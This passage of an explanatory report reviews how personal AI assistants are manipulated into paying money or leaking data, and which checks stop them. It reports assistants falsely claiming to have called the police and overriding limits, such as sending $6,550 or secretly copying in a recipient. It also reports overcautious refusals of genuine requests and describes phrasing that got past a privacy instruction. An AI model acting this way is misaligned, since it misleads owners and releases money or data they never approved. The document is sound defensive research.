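The assistants already had instructions to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel, but in the Chinese tasks they checked on average only about 14.5% of the claims they should have checked. At the two easier difficulty levels, an assistant that called the supposed relative would have learned that the story was false. At the third level, the assistants could not reach anyone, and successful attacks rose sharply. At the hardest level, accomplices answered the calls. In one of those conversations, DeepSeek V4 contacted all five available sources, heard the false story confirmed,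 and sent $6,550.

Assistants also claimed to have done things they had not done, such as calling the police. If Duarte's assistant reports that it has confirmed a request with Keogh, Duarte should check its log for the call or message.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, against practice attacks that GPT-5.4 had designed. They rewarded it for checking claims and penalised it for dangerous actions. The training cut successful attacks by more than half in both languages, but about four in ten still worked. In a separate test with genuine requests in Chinese, the trained model completed 87.5% of them and checked first in 77.5%.

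Adding five safety rules to GPT-5.4's instructions cut successful attacks much further, from 18.1% to 0.6% in Chinese and from 43.1% to 16.3% in English. But it also raised the share of genuine Chinese requests that the model refused from 45% to 55%. A researcher whose assistant refused half of her colleagues' genuine requests would probably soon switch the rules off.

### Getting the facts right and the permission wrong

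An assistant can get every fact right and still do something its owner never approved. Boots, whose framework separates identity, evidence and permission, tested this in 1,260 trials, published in October 2026. In these trials, an agent prepared a short brief about an event or a resource, and another agent urged it to release the brief outside the organisation. All senders were who they claimed to be.

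Reminding the agent of an earlier, narrower agreement had the largest effect. Without the reminder, the agent asked for an unapproved release in 26 of 60 trials. With it, the agent did so in 58 of 60, although its facts were correct every time. A request to Duarte that begins "as we agreed in the spring" could therefore be factually accurate and still ask for a release that no one approved.

Claims of authority made no measurable difference, but this offers little reassurance. In one version of the test, the agent asked for an unapproved release in all 60 trials even when nobody claimed authority, so such claims could not have raised the rate.

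Boots also compared defences. Showing the agent where a report had come from raised the rate of violations from 47.5% to 76.25%. Giving it checked evidence, along with instructions to compare each action with what the user had allowed, lowered the rate to 15%, and the agent still completed all 80 legitimate tasks. A separate program then compared every requested action with the permission record and blocked all the unapproved ones.

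All the trials used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks, so larger models may behave quite differently. This limitation matters less for the separate program, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

### Checks outside the model

Better instructions help to some extent. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test in which a message claimed that an outside company needed a patient's visit summary before it could pay a reimbursement. GPT-5.6 Luna drafted an email containing the private details in two of three runs. After the researchers repaired its instructions, it did so in none of three and asked the owner first.

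Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, tested a stricter instruction that resembles a call-back. The assistant had to check who was asking, ask the person the data concerned, and wait for a reply from that person's own account. GPT-4.1 mini's leak score, which combines how much leaked and how quickly, fell from 42.2% under a simpler consent rule to 7.1%.

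A year later, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) got past the stricter instruction in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. The instruction took effect only if the model recognised a request for information, and they found ways of asking that it did not recognise. The assistant then leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items. Their defence is a program outside the model that labels sensitive records and inspects everything the assistant sends or shares. In one test it cut leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. With this defence, the assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative.

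A simpler outside check holds a message until the user approves it. Olieslagers and colleagues tested Fo, an assistant sold by their employer, Wajo, with and without such checks. Fo avoided doing anything the user hadn't agreed to in 88% of the trap runs without the checks and 94% with them. Models with the same tools but only basic instructions did so in 59% to 75% of runs, so most of the gain came from other things Fo adds to the model, such as fuller instructions. Fo also needed more of its user's attention. When the user did want the action, they replied to Fo about 42 times per 100 tasks, compared with 6 to 19 times for the basic models.

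People seem to want a confirmation step before an AI agent sends an email. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students had an agent write and send an email, and all 20 identified the lack of this step as the riskiest part. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

An approval is useful only if the owner sees what the agent will do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes an agent that asked permission to email a report to one person while secretly copying in another. Fifteen AI models acting as approvers all accepted the request based on the agent's own description, but all rejected it when the surrounding software displayed the actual recipients instead. Human approvers might be less attentive, particularly after dozens of routine approvals.

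### Rules for a group's assistants

An assistant can safely do the following without asking:

- send a link to anything on the group's public list
- say whether its owner is free at a proposed time
- summarise mail for its owner and draft replies
- tell a sender that a request is waiting for a person

The assistant should not have standing access to restricted files. If Duarte needs help with the patient data, she can give it access to one folder for an afternoon. A separate program should enforce these limits, because the assistant may not recognise a request that breaks them.

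The assistant should pass to its owner anything that meets one of the four call-back triggers, which cover restricted files, payment details, access rights and new contact addresses. It should also check with her before writing to someone for the first time, accepting a commitment in her name or changing its own instructions. It should notify her through a channel the requester can't write to, such as an app on her phone. Duarte then makes the call-back herself, because assistants in the benchmark rarely checked and sometimes claimed to have acted when they hadn't.

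The same rules should apply when the requester is another program, because an impostor can easily claim to be a colleague's AI assistant. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) gives the example of a model that refused to release a patient's record, but released all nine private fields when one sentence in its instructions described the recipient as an AI agent.

Messages that an assistant sends without review should come from its own address, such as keogh-assistant@northlab.example, and carry a line such as "Martin Keogh's assistant wrote this. He has not read it." Partners can then agree never to release restricted items to an assistant's address. The label helps partners understand honest messages, but it can't expose an impostor, who would leave it out. If Keogh reads and approves a draft, he can send it from his own account as his message. His address can show that he approved a message only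 if the assistant has no permission to send from it.

The assistant also needs its own signing key, because if it can use Keogh's, a valid signature no longer shows that he saw the message. Chugh and colleagues propose that agents sign every message in a way that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, describes related systems that give agents limited identities and record whose authority each action relied on.

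| Rule | What tests show |
|---|---|
| A separate program blocks whatever the permission record doesn't allow | Blocked every unapproved release in Boots's trials; a related check cut leaks from 52.2% to 0.5% in one of Shim and colleagues' tests |
| Hold certain messages until the owner approves | Tested as part of Fo's checks, which raised its score from 88% to 94%; the company tested its own product |
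| Show the owner the real recipients and content | Changed the decision of all 15 AI approvers; not tested on people |
| Notify the owner through a channel the requester can't use | Not tested alone; attacks in the benchmark succeeded more often when no honest channel was available |
| Release only public items without asking | Not tested |
| Give only free or busy times | Not tested; the calendar experiment shows the need |
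| Treat programs and people alike | Not tested; one example shows the need |
| Mark and sign messages that an assistant writes | Proposed, not tested |
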